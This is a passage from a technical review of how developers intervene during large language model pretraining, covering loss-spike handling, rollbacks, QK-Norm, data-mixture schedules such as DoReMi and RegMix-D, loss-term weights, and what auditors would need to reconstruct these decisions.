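- From about 116 billion tokens, the gradient norm crept upwards. An error in the low-precision attention code was setting part of the gradient to zero, and a learned scale factor kept growing to compensate. The team corrected the code and removed the scale factor.
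- After about 2,000 steps, the gradient norm of the first block of layers exceeded 1,000. For most matrix multiplications, the program rounded the weights to 8-bit integers with a learned spacing between the levels, and this spacing had drifted until rounding error swamped the weights. The team began to recompute the spacing from the weights at every step, which added about 2% to the time per step.

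Neither fault appears in the released model's history, so the history alone does not explain why its skip rule triggered so rarely.

Marin's skip rule, modelled on one from the OLMo models, skipped any update whose norm was more than two standard deviations above the average, with both figures calculated over the last 128 steps. Such a relative limit can carry over to another model without retuning, whereas a fixed limit might not, because a norm of 5 might be rare in one model and routine in another. But the rule also discards some healthy updates, about 23 in every 1,000 if update norms followed a bell curve. It could also miss a slow rise in the norms, because the average would rise with them.

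### Skipping data

Engineers have often blamed spikes on particular batches of data. The best-known case is PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. Sakip and colleagues recount that its developers saw roughly 20 spikes, and each time returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. This worked, but the same batches caused no spike when the team trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the data could only have been part of the cause.

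The *K2-Horizon* models give newer evidence for this. The K2 Team trained its 7B and 32B models on identical batches in the same order, but the 7B model had 403 spikes on the path to its final weights and the 32B model had 100. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and even their peak learning rate, but had 225 and 30 spikes. If bad batches were enough to cause spikes, the counts within each pair should have been much closer.

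Chen and colleagues tested data skipping directly. They trained a 162-million-parameter model at a learning rate high enough to cause frequent spikes, and found that a few tokens with very high losses accounted for most of each spike's height. Masking as little as 0.2% of the tokens, those with losses far above recent levels, removed the major spikes but consistently made the training loss converge less well. One likely reason is that a model often has the most to learn from tokens it predicts badly.

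The masked tokens were not necessarily bad data either. In the most extreme case, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" after reading "Command". It gave a much higher probability to the ending "ible", which resulted in a loss of 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7. The text was ordinary, but the model was in a state where small changes in wording greatly changed its output.

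The researchers skipped any whole batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and restored an earlier state of the optimizer, but this helped only briefly before more spikes followed. Adding trainable scale factors to the normalization layers, which keep internal signals at a steady size, worked much better and greatly reduced the fast spikes in all five pairs of runs. Many language models already have these factors. The learning rate in these experiments was hundreds of times higher than in the K2-Horizon runs, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models, but the pattern agrees with what the PaLM team saw.

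Skipping data makes more sense when the data are worthless. In a controlled experiment, *Reactive Optimizers* inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training data of a small image classifier, without telling the agent in charge of training. The first two stretches lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points. The agent tried reducing the influence of high losses, then clipping, and finally wrote a filter that skipped batches whose losses were far above those of recent clean batches. A model has nothing to learn from random labels, so the filter loses little useful data here. In ordinary text, it would also skip passages that are merely difficult.

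### Forty rollbacks in the K2-Horizon run

The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. It calls a return to the latest checkpoint a "restart" and uses "rollback" only for returns to earlier checkpoints.

A monitor read the loss every 30 minutes. If it found ten consecutive steps in which every loss was above 0.97 and the highest was above 1.2, it had the program resume from the last checkpoint before the first of those steps. The first condition excludes isolated jumps, like the single-step spike to 1.07, and the second excludes small but lasting rises. A more sensitive test, with a window of five steps, only notified engineers.

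The 375B model trained for 450,000 steps in two phases. It had 40 rollbacks, 29 of them in the first phase. Thirty-five of the rollbacks followed a spike. The longest went back 4,217 steps and discarded training on about 141 billion tokens.

Late in the first phase, a short rollback was sometimes not enough. Around step 199,555, the loss rose to about 18, twenty times its normal level, and training resumed from step 199,500. Of the ten resumes that the team describes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within the next four steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared later. The run kept failing near step 200,520 and resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times. It continued only after a rollback to step 200,000.

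The likely explanation is that the saved weights were already close to failure. A replay never follows the original run exactly, because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order and the rounding differs. These differences stay tiny over 40 steps, so the model reaches the same data in nearly the same state and fails again, but over 3,500 steps they have time to grow and the model reaches the data in a different state. If that is right, a deep rollback works partly by chance and leaves the underlying instability in place, which is consistent with the continuing spikes.

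The monitor can return to the same checkpoint any number of times. The team deliberately set no limit because an engineer can infer from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint is bad. The monitor's returns are rule-based feedback, but the engineer then uses discretion to decide how much further back to go.

Most of the instability happened on discarded branches:

| | Spikes on the path to the final model | Spikes on discarded branches | Discarded share |
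|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (210,000 steps) | 83 | 184 | 69% |
| Phase 2 (240,000 steps) | 71 | 38 | 35% |

Someone who had only the final model's history would see 154 of the 376 spikes. The 222 discarded spikes include repeats, because the team counted a spike again each time a replay ran into it. The forty-odd resumes from step 200,500 could account for a good part of the first-phase total.

It is unclear why the second phase was more stable. The team changed the data mixture between the phases, discarded the optimizer state and raised the learning rate again from near zero, and any of these could have helped. The team suspects that spikes continued because the learning rate stayed constant. In the six runs or phases at a constant peak rate, between 43% and 67% of the spikes fell in the first 40% of training. In the 0.9B model, whose rate followed a cosine decay, 91% did. That model was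 also the smallest and had a different training recipe, so this comparison is only suggestive. If the team is right, keeping the learning rate constant for a long stretch gives flexibility but requires more interventions.

### DeepSeek-V4's temporary change of routing

DeepSeek's engineers also found that rollbacks restored training only until the spikes returned. In their mixture-of-experts models, most layers contain hundreds of small networks (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them (six of 256 in the Flash model, plus one that every token uses). *DeepSeek-V4* links the spikes to extremely large values inside these layers, which the routing seemed to make worse.

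The engineers responded with Anticipatory Routing, which chooses experts using slightly older weights. At step t, the network processes the batch with its current weights θₜ, but the choice of experts comes from the weights Δt steps earlier, θₜ₋Δₜ. To avoid keeping two copies of the model in memory, the program fetches the batch for step t early, at step t − Δt, computes the expert choices with the weights it has then, and stores them. A sudden change in the weights therefore can't immediately change which experts receive the tokens, which may break the loop between routing and large values. DeepSeek states that it does not fully understand why the method works.

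Anticipatory Routing adds about 20% to the training time while it is on. The program therefore uses it only after detecting a loss spike. It rolls training back a short way, turns on Anticipatory Routing, and later returns to normal routing. If Anticipatory Routing were active for 3% of a run, it would lengthen the run by 0.6%. DeepSeek reports that this procedure prevented the spikes from recurring without making the models worse.

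A second measure, which stayed on throughout, removed the extreme values directly. Each expert multiplies two internal signals, and DeepSeek limited one to between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, so their product could not exceed 100 in size. Because DeepSeek used both measures, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. DeepSeek does not publish the detection threshold, the delay Δt, how long each episode lasted or how many there were, so readers cannot work out when the first measure was triggered.

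### Changing the architecture of Marin 32B

Marin built its 32B model by scaling up the recipe of its 8B model. The larger model's loss spiked much more often, but for about 70,000 steps it recovered quickly each time. When the engineers publicly asked for opinions, some people told them the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable.

After the lower clipping threshold failed, the engineers added the skip rule and, at about step 72,200, a filter that shrank any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. These measures may have made the spikes less severe but did not stop them. The engineers then accidentally switched the filter off from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have made the instability worse. By step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable.

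The engineers first tried to rescue the run without changing the network. They rebuilt the optimizer state from the last good checkpoint, including the history of update sizes that the filter needed. The gradients were stable for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes returned. They also replaced Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer. Muon looked promising at first, but the loss eventually began to climb steadily.

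Finally, they went back to the weights of step 80,000 and added QK-Norm to the attention layers. Attention computes a score q · k / √d for a pair of tokens, where the query q from one token and the key k from the other are lists of d numbers. If queries and keys grow during training, the scores can become huge, and each token then attends almost entirely to a single other token. QK-Norm first rescales every query and key to a length of √d. In Marin's model d is 128, so the rescaling by itself keeps the scores between about −11.3 and 11.3. Many versions then multiply by a learned scale factor, which can let the scores grow again. The OPEN-1B team removed this kind of factor because it grew without limit in one of their earlier runs.

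The loss rose right after the switch because the old weights had been trained without QK-Norm. It recovered after about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or about 6.5 billion according to an account that Marin's engineers posted in 2025. Either way, the recovery took only 200 to 300 steps, fewer than the 1,000 steps over which the engineers warmed the learning rate up again. The engineers noticed that part of this quick recovery came from the warmup, since a low learning rate temporarily reduces the loss. The loss dipped temporarily, then settled slightly below its old level.

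The spikes disappeared and had not returned by step 160,000, when the cooldown began. The restart also changed the learning rate and brought back the update filter, so QK-Norm was not the only difference. But the earlier restart also had a working filter, and spikes returned within a few thousand steps. The 80,000 steps without a spike make QK-Norm by far the most convincing explanation. Marin's engineers knew about QK-Norm from the start but left it out because their 8B model and a 70B trial were stable without it.

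### Automatic and human responses

| Run | What the program did | What people did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | Clipped at 1.0 and skipped five steps above a norm of 5 | Fixed two design faults found in other runs | The fixes removed both faults; nobody can say what the two skips prevented |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Clipped at 1.0 and returned to a recent checkpoint after ten high losses | Chose deeper rollbacks | The run got past each spike, but new ones followed |
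| DeepSeek-V4 | Rolled back briefly and switched on Anticipatory Routing | Designed the rule and limited the signals inside experts | The spikes stopped recurring |
| Marin 32B | Clipped gradients, shrank large updates and skipped steps | Tightened and added rules, tried Muon, then added QK-Norm | The rules softened the spikes at most, and QK-Norm ended them |

People can also change an automatic rule during a run, and each change is discretionary even if the rule then acts automatically. To recompute which updates the Marin program altered, an auditor would need the dates on which each rule was active, including the accidental gap in the update filter. An auditor would also need to know whether and when the K2 Team changed its thresholds. The loss averaged 0.88 near the end of the first phase, but new data raised it to about 1.0 for most of the second. A limit of 0.97 would then have been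 below the normal loss. The team notes that its thresholds need retuning when the loss shifts, but it lists only one set.

A log of rollbacks does not always show who ordered them either. The K2 Team classified its 40 rollbacks by distance, regardless of whether the monitor or an engineer had triggered them. The published loss curve for one of the resumes near step 199,500 shows that the loss was still normal at the checkpoint and rose above 9 at step 199,540, and that the run stopped at step 199,543. The monitor's rule required ten high losses in a row, so it could not have caused that stop, which must have come from an engineer, a hardware fault or some other rule.

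## Changing the data mixture

Changing the mixture can raise the normal loss even when nothing is wrong with the run, as it did for the K2 Team's largest model, so anyone reading the other measurements has to know when the mixture changed. A mixture change is also harder to specify exactly than a learning-rate change, which alters a single number. A mixture is a list of shares, and the data the model trains on also depends on what the files contain and on how and in what order the program draws examples.

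### From shares to batches

If the program picks the source of each example at random, the share of code varies from batch to batch. With a mixture of 5% code, a batch of 1,000 examples contains 50 code examples on average, and usually between about 36 and 64. Marin's software instead takes a steady proportion from every source. Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a much coarser method in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*. Their program made eight random draws per step, each taking text from a single source, so one step could use at most eight of their 22 sources.

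A source's share of the data mixture and the length of the run determine how many times the model trains on that source. Suppose a source contains 10 billion tokens and has a share of 2%. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, it supplies 20 billion, so the model trains on it twice. If the developers double the length of the run and keep the shares the same, the model trains on it four times.

Developers of multilingual models often compute all the shares from a single number, the temperature T. If pᵢ is language i's share of the available text, its share of the training data is

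kᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

With a temperature of T = 1, the shares stay as they are, and a higher T makes them more equal. Chen and colleagues' survey of data mixing lists a model called mmBERT, whose temperature rose from 1.43 to 2.00 and then to 3.33. For two languages with 90% and 10% of the text, those temperatures would give the smaller language 18%, 25% and 34% of the training data. A log of this change needs only the three temperatures, the steps at which they took effect, and the amount of text in each language.

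### Planned stages and later adjustments

Many developers plan a new mixture for the cooldown. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes finishing pretraining and then restarting training on mixtures aimed at particular domains, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The developers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens before this switch because it had been trained with a higher peak learning rate from the start. Someone who knew only the general recipe could not have worked out that switch point.

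In an older example, Meta's developers adjusted Llama 3's data mixture several times during pretraining, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They raised the shares of non-English text and mathematics, added newer web pages in the later stages, and reduced the share of data that they later identified as lower quality. The reduction was almost certainly discretionary, since developers can't plan to cut specific data before they find its faults. The other changes could have been planned or discretionary, but a reader can't tell which because Meta's description gives no shares or dates.

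Developers also revise a mixture many times before the final run begins. *Olmix* (2026) describes a method for updating a mixture as a team adds, removes, splits or revises data sources during development. It distinguishes this from online methods, which adjust each source's share during the final run. Only online adjustments are mid-run changes, but a project's history may record both kinds of change in the same place.

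### Why the data and the learning rate belong together

The best time to introduce new data depends on the learning-rate schedule, and the best schedule depends on when the new data is introduced. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, published in October 2026, tested this in more than 250 runs. The main model, which had 630 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed part of which was mathematics.

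Suppose mathematics may make up a fraction α of the tokens in this last period of T steps. The developers can save it all for a pure mathematics stage at the end, or start earlier and mix it with web text. If the mathematics share after the switch is γ, the switch has to come at step

τ = T · (1 − α/γ)

With α = 10%, a pure stage (γ = 100%) covers the last 10% of the steps, and a half-and-half mixture (γ = 50%) covers the last 20%.

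Starting early with a mixture gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the period, but the pure stage at the end was best when the rate stayed constant. This is probably because each example changes the model less when the learning rate is low, so a team that saves its best data for the end of a long decay loses some of the benefit. Starting earlier avoids this, but later training on web text can weaken what the model learned from the mathematics.

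The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after the mathematics data was added and lowering it only near the end. The researchers varied the start of the decay in 19 sets of runs. In every set, the best decay took up between 10% and 40% of the steps after the new data was added, and it beat both a constant learning rate and a decay that started with the new data. The models were small, and the researchers judged each schedule by its loss on the specialised data, so the best timing for a large general model may differ. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the common practice of changing the data and starting the decay at the same step, as Marin did in the cooldown of its 32B model.

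Judging a stage by itself can also mislead because its effect depends on the learning rate used earlier. In the OLMo 2 experiments, a higher learning rate in pretraining made the later stage more effective, but the gain only offset the loss in pretraining. An auditor assessing a mixture change therefore needs the learning rate before, during and after it.

### Adjusting the shares from measurements

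Some programs recompute the mixture during training. A common update multiplies each share by a factor that depends on a score, then divides by the total so that the shares still sum to 1:

new kᵢ = kᵢ · exp(r · sᵢ) / Σⱼ kⱼ · exp(r · sⱼ)

Here kᵢ is the current share of source i, sᵢ is its score, and r determines how strongly the program reacts to the scores. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that several published methods use this form and differ mainly in how they compute the score. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) scores each source by its excess loss, which is how much worse the model currently does on that source than a reference model trained beforehand.

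Suppose the shares are 60% web pages, 25% code and 15% mathematics, with excess losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With r = 1, the value that Xie and colleagues used, one update works as follows:

| Source | Old share | Excess loss | Share × exp(excess loss) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.663 | 52.0% |
| Code | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.337 | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.273 | 21.5% |

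The new shares also include 0.1% of an equal mixture, a correction from DoReMi that keeps any source from disappearing. Code's excess loss is three times that of web pages, but its share hardly changes because the share of mathematics grows faster. An auditor needs the scores of all the sources to recompute any one share.

DoReMi applies this update only while training a small model. During that run, it samples all sources equally and multiplies each source's loss by its share. It then averages the shares over the run and uses the average as a fixed mixture for the large model. With a 280-million-parameter small model, the method raised one collection of web pages from 11% to 61% of the data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture needed 2.6 times fewer steps to reach the accuracy of one trained on the default mixture.

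Mixtures found this way don't always carry over to other settings. When Xie and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model for the search, the method mainly favoured a different web collection. Albalak and colleagues tried the published DoReMi shares with another tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and the shares did slightly worse than the default mixture. Shares recomputed for that tokenizer did better than the default. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes a case where the ranking of sources reversed when the amount of data grew tenfold.

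These failures are a reason to adjust the mixture while training the large model itself, and Chen and colleagues describe many ways to do this. Adaptive methods compute each source's share directly from the model's losses or gradients. Externally guided methods pass measurements to a separate controller, such as a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The rules for setting shares can conflict. ADO gives more weight to sources on which further training would lower the loss fastest, while GRAPE gives more weight to sources on which the model is improving slowly. An outsider who sees a source's share rise but doesn't know the rule therefore can't tell whether the model was improving quickly or slowly on that source.

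The online method of Albalak and colleagues favours sources with a high current loss. The survey instead describes it as rewarding sources whose loss has recently fallen, so an auditor should work from the code or the original paper. The program updates the sources' shares at nearly every step and measures the loss only on sources it has randomly drawn. An auditor would need the draws and losses from their whole 100,000-step run to recompute its mixture.

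In that run, a 1-billion-parameter model reached the final perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) of the next best method in 19% fewer steps. But part of the rule's success may come from making the shares more equal, rather than from feedback. The factor that multiplies the losses in its formula shrinks during training, which pushes the shares towards equality almost regardless of the losses. The measured shares did become more equal, and the main comparison favoured an equal mixture because it gave all 22 sources the same weight. Albalak and colleagues did not test a fixed equal mixture.

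### RegMix-D: one predictor, used before or during training

*REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares a planned and a reactive mixture from the same predictor. It builds on RegMix, an existing method that trains hundreds of very small models on different mixtures, fits a regression model that predicts the final loss from the mixture, and chooses a fixed mixture with a low predicted loss.

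RegMix-D also uses the losses that the small models had along the way. Its regression model f takes the current step t, a mixture m and the current loss ℓ, and predicts the loss at the next measuring point:

f(t, m, ℓ) ≈ next loss

The 512 small models each have five points at which the mixture can change, which gives 512 × 5 = 2,560 training examples for f. To choose a mixture, the program generates 100,000 random candidates around the original shares, predicts the next loss for each, and averages the 128 best.

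In the offline version, the program writes the whole schedule before the large model starts training, so these are scheduled changes. It chooses the first new mixture, then uses the loss that f predicts for that mixture as the input for the next choice. The small models train for 1,000 steps and the large one for 25,000, so a change at step 200 of the small run would become a change at step 5,000 of the large one.

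In the online version, f stays frozen but the program gives it the large model's measured loss at each switch point. A large model has a lower loss than a small one at the same stage, so the program first scales the measurement up:

adjusted loss = measured loss · (size ratio)^β

Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.05. The large model had 1,000 times as many parameters as the small ones, so the multiplier was 1,000^0.05, or about 1.41, and a measured loss of 2.5 became 3.53. This method is rule-based feedback, with five decisions in the whole run.

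Zhao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and averaged its scores over 13 tasks:

| Method | Small models | Mixture in the large run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pile shares | None | Fixed | 44.80 |
| DoReMi | Published mixture | Fixed | 47.10 |
| RegMix | 512 | Fixed | 47.41 |
| RegMix-D offline | 128 | Scheduled | 47.93 |
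| RegMix-D online | 128 | Rule-based | 48.15 |
| RegMix-D offline | 512 | Scheduled | 48.09 |
| RegMix-D online | 512 | Rule-based | 48.44 |

Most of the improvement over the original shares came from choosing a better fixed mixture. Changing the mixture during the run added 0.5 to 1.0 points to the RegMix score, and only 0.2 to 0.35 of that came from reacting to measured losses. All 26 settings that Zhao and colleagues tried beat RegMix, some by very little (the lowest scored 47.47). But they trained each large model with only one random seed, so every comparison depends on a single RegMix run, and the gap between the online and offline versions could be noise.

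The tests of β also suggest that feedback from the measured loss adds little to the schedule. Values of β from 0.01 to 0.10 multiply the loss by factors from 1.07 to 2.0, yet the average score changed by at most 0.25 points. Either f chooses similar mixtures for very different losses, or different mixtures work about equally well.

The online version lengthened the large run by only 0.37%, but training 512 small models took about 256 processor-hours, compared with about 174 for the large run. Using 128 small models reduced this to 64 processor-hours. That would be a negligible fraction of the compute for a run with trillions of tokens, though mixtures found with such tiny models might not work at that scale.

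An auditor of the offline version needs the five switch points, the mixtures and a record of the data the program drew. The developers can hand over the schedule before training begins, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on an explanation written afterwards. To find out where the schedule came from, the auditor would also need the small models' losses, the regression model and the random seed for the candidates. Retraining a few of the small models as a spot check would take about half an hour per model on one processor.

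For the online version, the schedule doesn't exist until the run is over. The auditor would need the frozen regression model, β, the candidate settings and seed, and the five measured losses. With these, a program could recompute every choice in minutes. To check the losses, the auditor would need the checkpoint from each switch point and the held-out text the developers used to measure them. The auditor would also need evidence that f and β stayed the same throughout, because refitting f halfway through would be a discretionary change.

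### Does changing the mixture beat a good fixed one?

Chen and colleagues decline to rank the methods in their survey because the studies divide data into sources differently, use different models and budgets, and measure the resources used differently. They note that giving each source an equal share, or a share proportional to its available text, remains a strong baseline. A few studies have compared methods under the same conditions, with mixed results.

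Chen, Hu and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources. None of the existing methods they tested consistently beat equal shares, and the worst result was 6.9 perplexity points behind. Their own method, Aioli, adjusts the mixture during the run by estimating how training on each source affects the loss on the others. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average. When the starting mixture came from a run that was too short, adjusting it with Aioli during the full run improved the result in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average.

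Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, compared the natural proportions of a text collection with DoReMi and the online method of Albalak and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at two data sizes and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question:

| | MMLU, 6 billion tokens | MMLU, 30 billion tokens | Log perplexity, 6 billion | Log perplexity, 30 billion |
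|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 25.27% | 25.51% | 4.217 | 3.584 |
| DoReMi | 25.84% | 25.97% | 4.134 | 3.562 |
| Online mixing | 26.04% | 25.63% | 4.244 | 3.429 |

Liang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods beat static ones, but they count DoReMi as dynamic even though it gives the large model a fixed mixture. DoReMi and the method that changed the mixture during the run are each ahead on one measure at each size. The MMLU scores are all within about one point of the 25% that guessing would give, so the perplexities are more informative.

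The most careful comparison is *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, logic and science problems. It compared three rules for adapting the mixture during training with a fixed equal mixture, using the same 12 random seeds for each. The first rule favoured subjects with low rewards, the second favoured those with large learning signals or few samples so far, and the third favoured those whose rewards were changing quickly. The rules scored 0.45, 0.61 and 0.16 points above the fixed mixture, but all three 95% confidence intervals included zero. Training itself improved the model by 7.76 points.

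The best rule's gain narrowly missed significance, with an interval from −0.02 to 1.25, so a small benefit is possible. But a second set of 12 runs that also used equal shares, the control for other experiments, averaged 0.77 points more than the fixed mixture in this comparison, which is a larger difference than any of the gains from adapting. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the fixed mixture averaged higher than all three rules. The runs lasted only 300 steps, so the rules had little time to help.

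So far, the evidence for changing a poor default mixture is much stronger than the evidence for continually adjusting a good one. None of these studies tested an online rule at close to the scale of a modern pretraining run. Late stages with better data raise a separate question, because developers have only a limited amount of such data and have to decide when to use it.

*DataFlex-RL* also describes 12 early runs in which the software gave the reward level to two of the rules, although each should have used a different measurement. An auditor who checked only the rules' names in the configuration files would have thought the runs were correct. Liang, Chen and colleagues kept these runs on record but excluded them from the results.

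### Marin 32B's two cooldowns

The spikes in Marin's 32B model had stopped by step 160,000, and training had completed one pass through the main web collection. The engineers then began a 32,000-step cooldown, about 1.07 trillion tokens, during which the learning rate fell linearly. About 70% of the cooldown data came from the same web collection. The rest came from sources the engineers considered better, including scientific papers, mathematics and question-and-answer sites. They called this attempt Bison.

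The finished model did well on most benchmarks, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The engineers found that a bundle of mathematics data had included GSM8K test questions. They had since changed the preprocessing code to remove the file containing those questions, but the training program read a cached copy of the old data that was still on the cluster.

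Test questions in the training data normally raise a model's score, but these copies were formatted differently from the standard evaluation, which marks calculations with special tags. The model had apparently learned the questions without the tags, so it did worse when the tags appeared. If the formats had matched, the score would probably have looked excellent, and the engineers might never have investigated.

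Near step 190,000, the training loss also moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. This normally happens when developers change the mixture, but nobody had. The engineers suspected the shuffle, the procedure that determines the order in which the program reads the examples in each source. For a source with N examples, it used the formula

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

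where x is the position in the reading order and p(x) is the number of the example to read. If a and N have no common factor, the program reads every example exactly once. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, which looks reasonably mixed. With N = 1,000,000 and the same a, the program goes through the whole file three times from beginning to end, reading every third example. If the file begins with news and ends with forum posts, the model gets a long stretch of news followed by a long stretch of forum posts. The shares of the sources stay correct throughout, but the kind of text within a source changes.

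The engineers abandoned Bison and restarted from step 160,000, calling the new attempt Mantis. They replaced the formula with a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary digits of each position into two halves and repeatedly scrambles them using keys like those in a cipher. Like the formula, the shuffle reads every example once and needs no stored list, but it maps neighbouring positions to widely scattered examples. The engineers also replaced the contaminated mathematics bundle with other mathematics data and kept the same learning-rate schedule. Near step 174,000, they added a source of educational Python code and reduced the other high-quality sources to make room.

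| Benchmark | Bison | Mantis |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| Average of 19 benchmarks | 63.0 | 65.2 |

Mantis was better on most benchmarks, and the unexplained shift in the training loss disappeared. The Python code probably explains much of the gain in programming, but the engineers changed the shuffle, the mathematics and the code in the same run, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed. The engineers also may not have added the Python source at the best time. By step 174,000 the learning rate had completed about 44% of its fall, so the model learned less from each new example than it would have at step 160,000.

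### The stated mixture and the data actually read

Bison's published mixture table listed the sources and their shares correctly, but an auditor could not have used it to find the test questions or the poor shuffle. The preprocessing code would also have misled the auditor, because the current version removed the test file while the cached data still contained it. To find the test questions, the auditor would have needed the cached files, or fingerprints of them to compare with a clean copy. Detecting the poor shuffle would have required the constants a and b and the original order of the files.

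The shares in the Mantis table add up to 100% without the Python source, which was added at about step 174,000, so the table describes the mixture only up to that step. The retrospective doesn't list the shares used for the remaining 18,000 steps, which were more than half of the cooldown. Even for a project as open as Marin, a reader would need the run's configuration to find them.

When developers don't publish their data mixture, outsiders can try to infer it. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) works from the tokenizer, which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of symbols. The order of the merges shows which pairs were common, which the method uses to estimate the shares of different kinds of text. For Meta's first LLaMA model, the estimate differed greatly from the published pretraining mixture.

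That mismatch doesn't prove that the published mixture was wrong, because developers can build a tokenizer from different data than they use for training. For Llama 3, the method estimated that 48.5% of the text used to build the new part of the vocabulary was non-English, while Meta reported a little over 5% for the training data. Developers also normally fix the tokenizer before pretraining begins, so it can't reveal anything they change during the run.

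## Changing the weights of loss terms and rewards

Developers can also keep the data the same and change how strongly each part of the training objective counts. The weighted sum that makes up the loss often looks like this:

total loss = L_next + λ_bal · L_bal + λ_mtp · L_mtp + λ_z · L_z

L_next is the ordinary next-token loss, and the other three terms are auxiliary. A new value of λ takes one line to log, but it changes what the total loss measures, so the loss curve becomes harder to interpret.

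### The usual extra terms

L_bal spreads the work among the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Without such a term, a router can send most tokens to the same few experts. The others then learn little, and the busy ones slow down the cluster. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form:

L_bal = n · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigned to that expert. With four experts, the value is 1 if they are equally busy and 4 if the router always picks the same one. A larger λ_bal evens out the loads, but it can harm the main task because the best expert for a token may already be busy.

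L_mtp trains an extra layer to predict a token further ahead. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. In a trial before the main run, adding L_mtp lengthened training by 7% and raised the score on the programming test HumanEval from 20.7% to 31.1%. The next-token loss stayed almost the same, so the main loss curve may not reveal an auxiliary term's large effect.

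L_z, or z-loss, is the square of log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …), where the z's are the logits. It penalises logits that drift up or down together. Logits of 0 and 1 give a penalty of 1.7. Adding 10 to both leaves the probabilities the same, apart from rounding, but raises the penalty to 128. Marin's engineers added a term of this kind in the last phases of training their 8B model.

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a 400-billion-parameter model from the company Arcee AI. In Trinity Large, DeepSeek-V4 and Mellum 2, at least one of these weights changed along the way:

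| | Balancing | Multi-token prediction | z-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.0001 | 0.3, then 0.1 | – |
| Trinity Large | 0.0001 | – | 0 by mistake, then 0.000001 |
| Mellum 2 | 0.001, then 0.0001 for fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.001 (on the router's scores) |

Kojic and colleagues lowered the balancing weight for fine-tuning because the router was already well balanced, and a strong penalty might have constrained it too much on the narrower data.

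### Why the totals before and after a change are not comparable

For both *DeepSeek-V4* models, DeepSeek set the weight of the multi-token prediction loss to 0.3 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.1 when the learning rate began to decay. DeepSeek gives no reason for the change. Perhaps the team wanted the last, small updates to mainly improve next-token prediction, which the finished model relies on.

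Suppose the next-token loss is 1.8 and the multi-token loss is 2.3 when the weight on the multi-token loss drops from 0.3 to 0.1. The total loss falls from 1.8 + 0.3 · 2.3 = 2.49 to 1.8 + 0.1 · 2.3 = 2.03, a drop of 0.46, although the model is the same. Because a falling learning rate usually lowers the loss too, someone who saw only the total could easily attribute the whole drop to the learning-rate decay.

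The solution is to compare the terms before weighting. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* notes that researchers usually look only at the unweighted next-token loss when they judge whether settings carry over between models. If a log records every unweighted term and every weight, a reader can also compute what the total would have been under the old weights.

Automatic rules that use the total loss can fail in the same way. If a team raises a weight and the total jumps by 0.2, a plateau rule won't register a new best until the total has fallen by at least that much. The rule may well cut the learning rate before then, even if every term is improving.

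The cut also affects some parts of the network more than others, because Adam and Muon largely cancel out the overall size of a gradient. Model weights that belong only to the extra prediction layer get their whole gradient from L_mtp, so they should keep changing at almost the same rate. In the shared layers, the gradients of all the loss terms add up, so the cut reduces the influence of L_mtp there.

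### Mellum 2's move to a smaller cluster

The balancing loss of Mellum 2 dropped noticeably about halfway through pretraining, although nobody had changed its weight. The team had just moved the run from 32 machines to 16 and kept the batch size the same.

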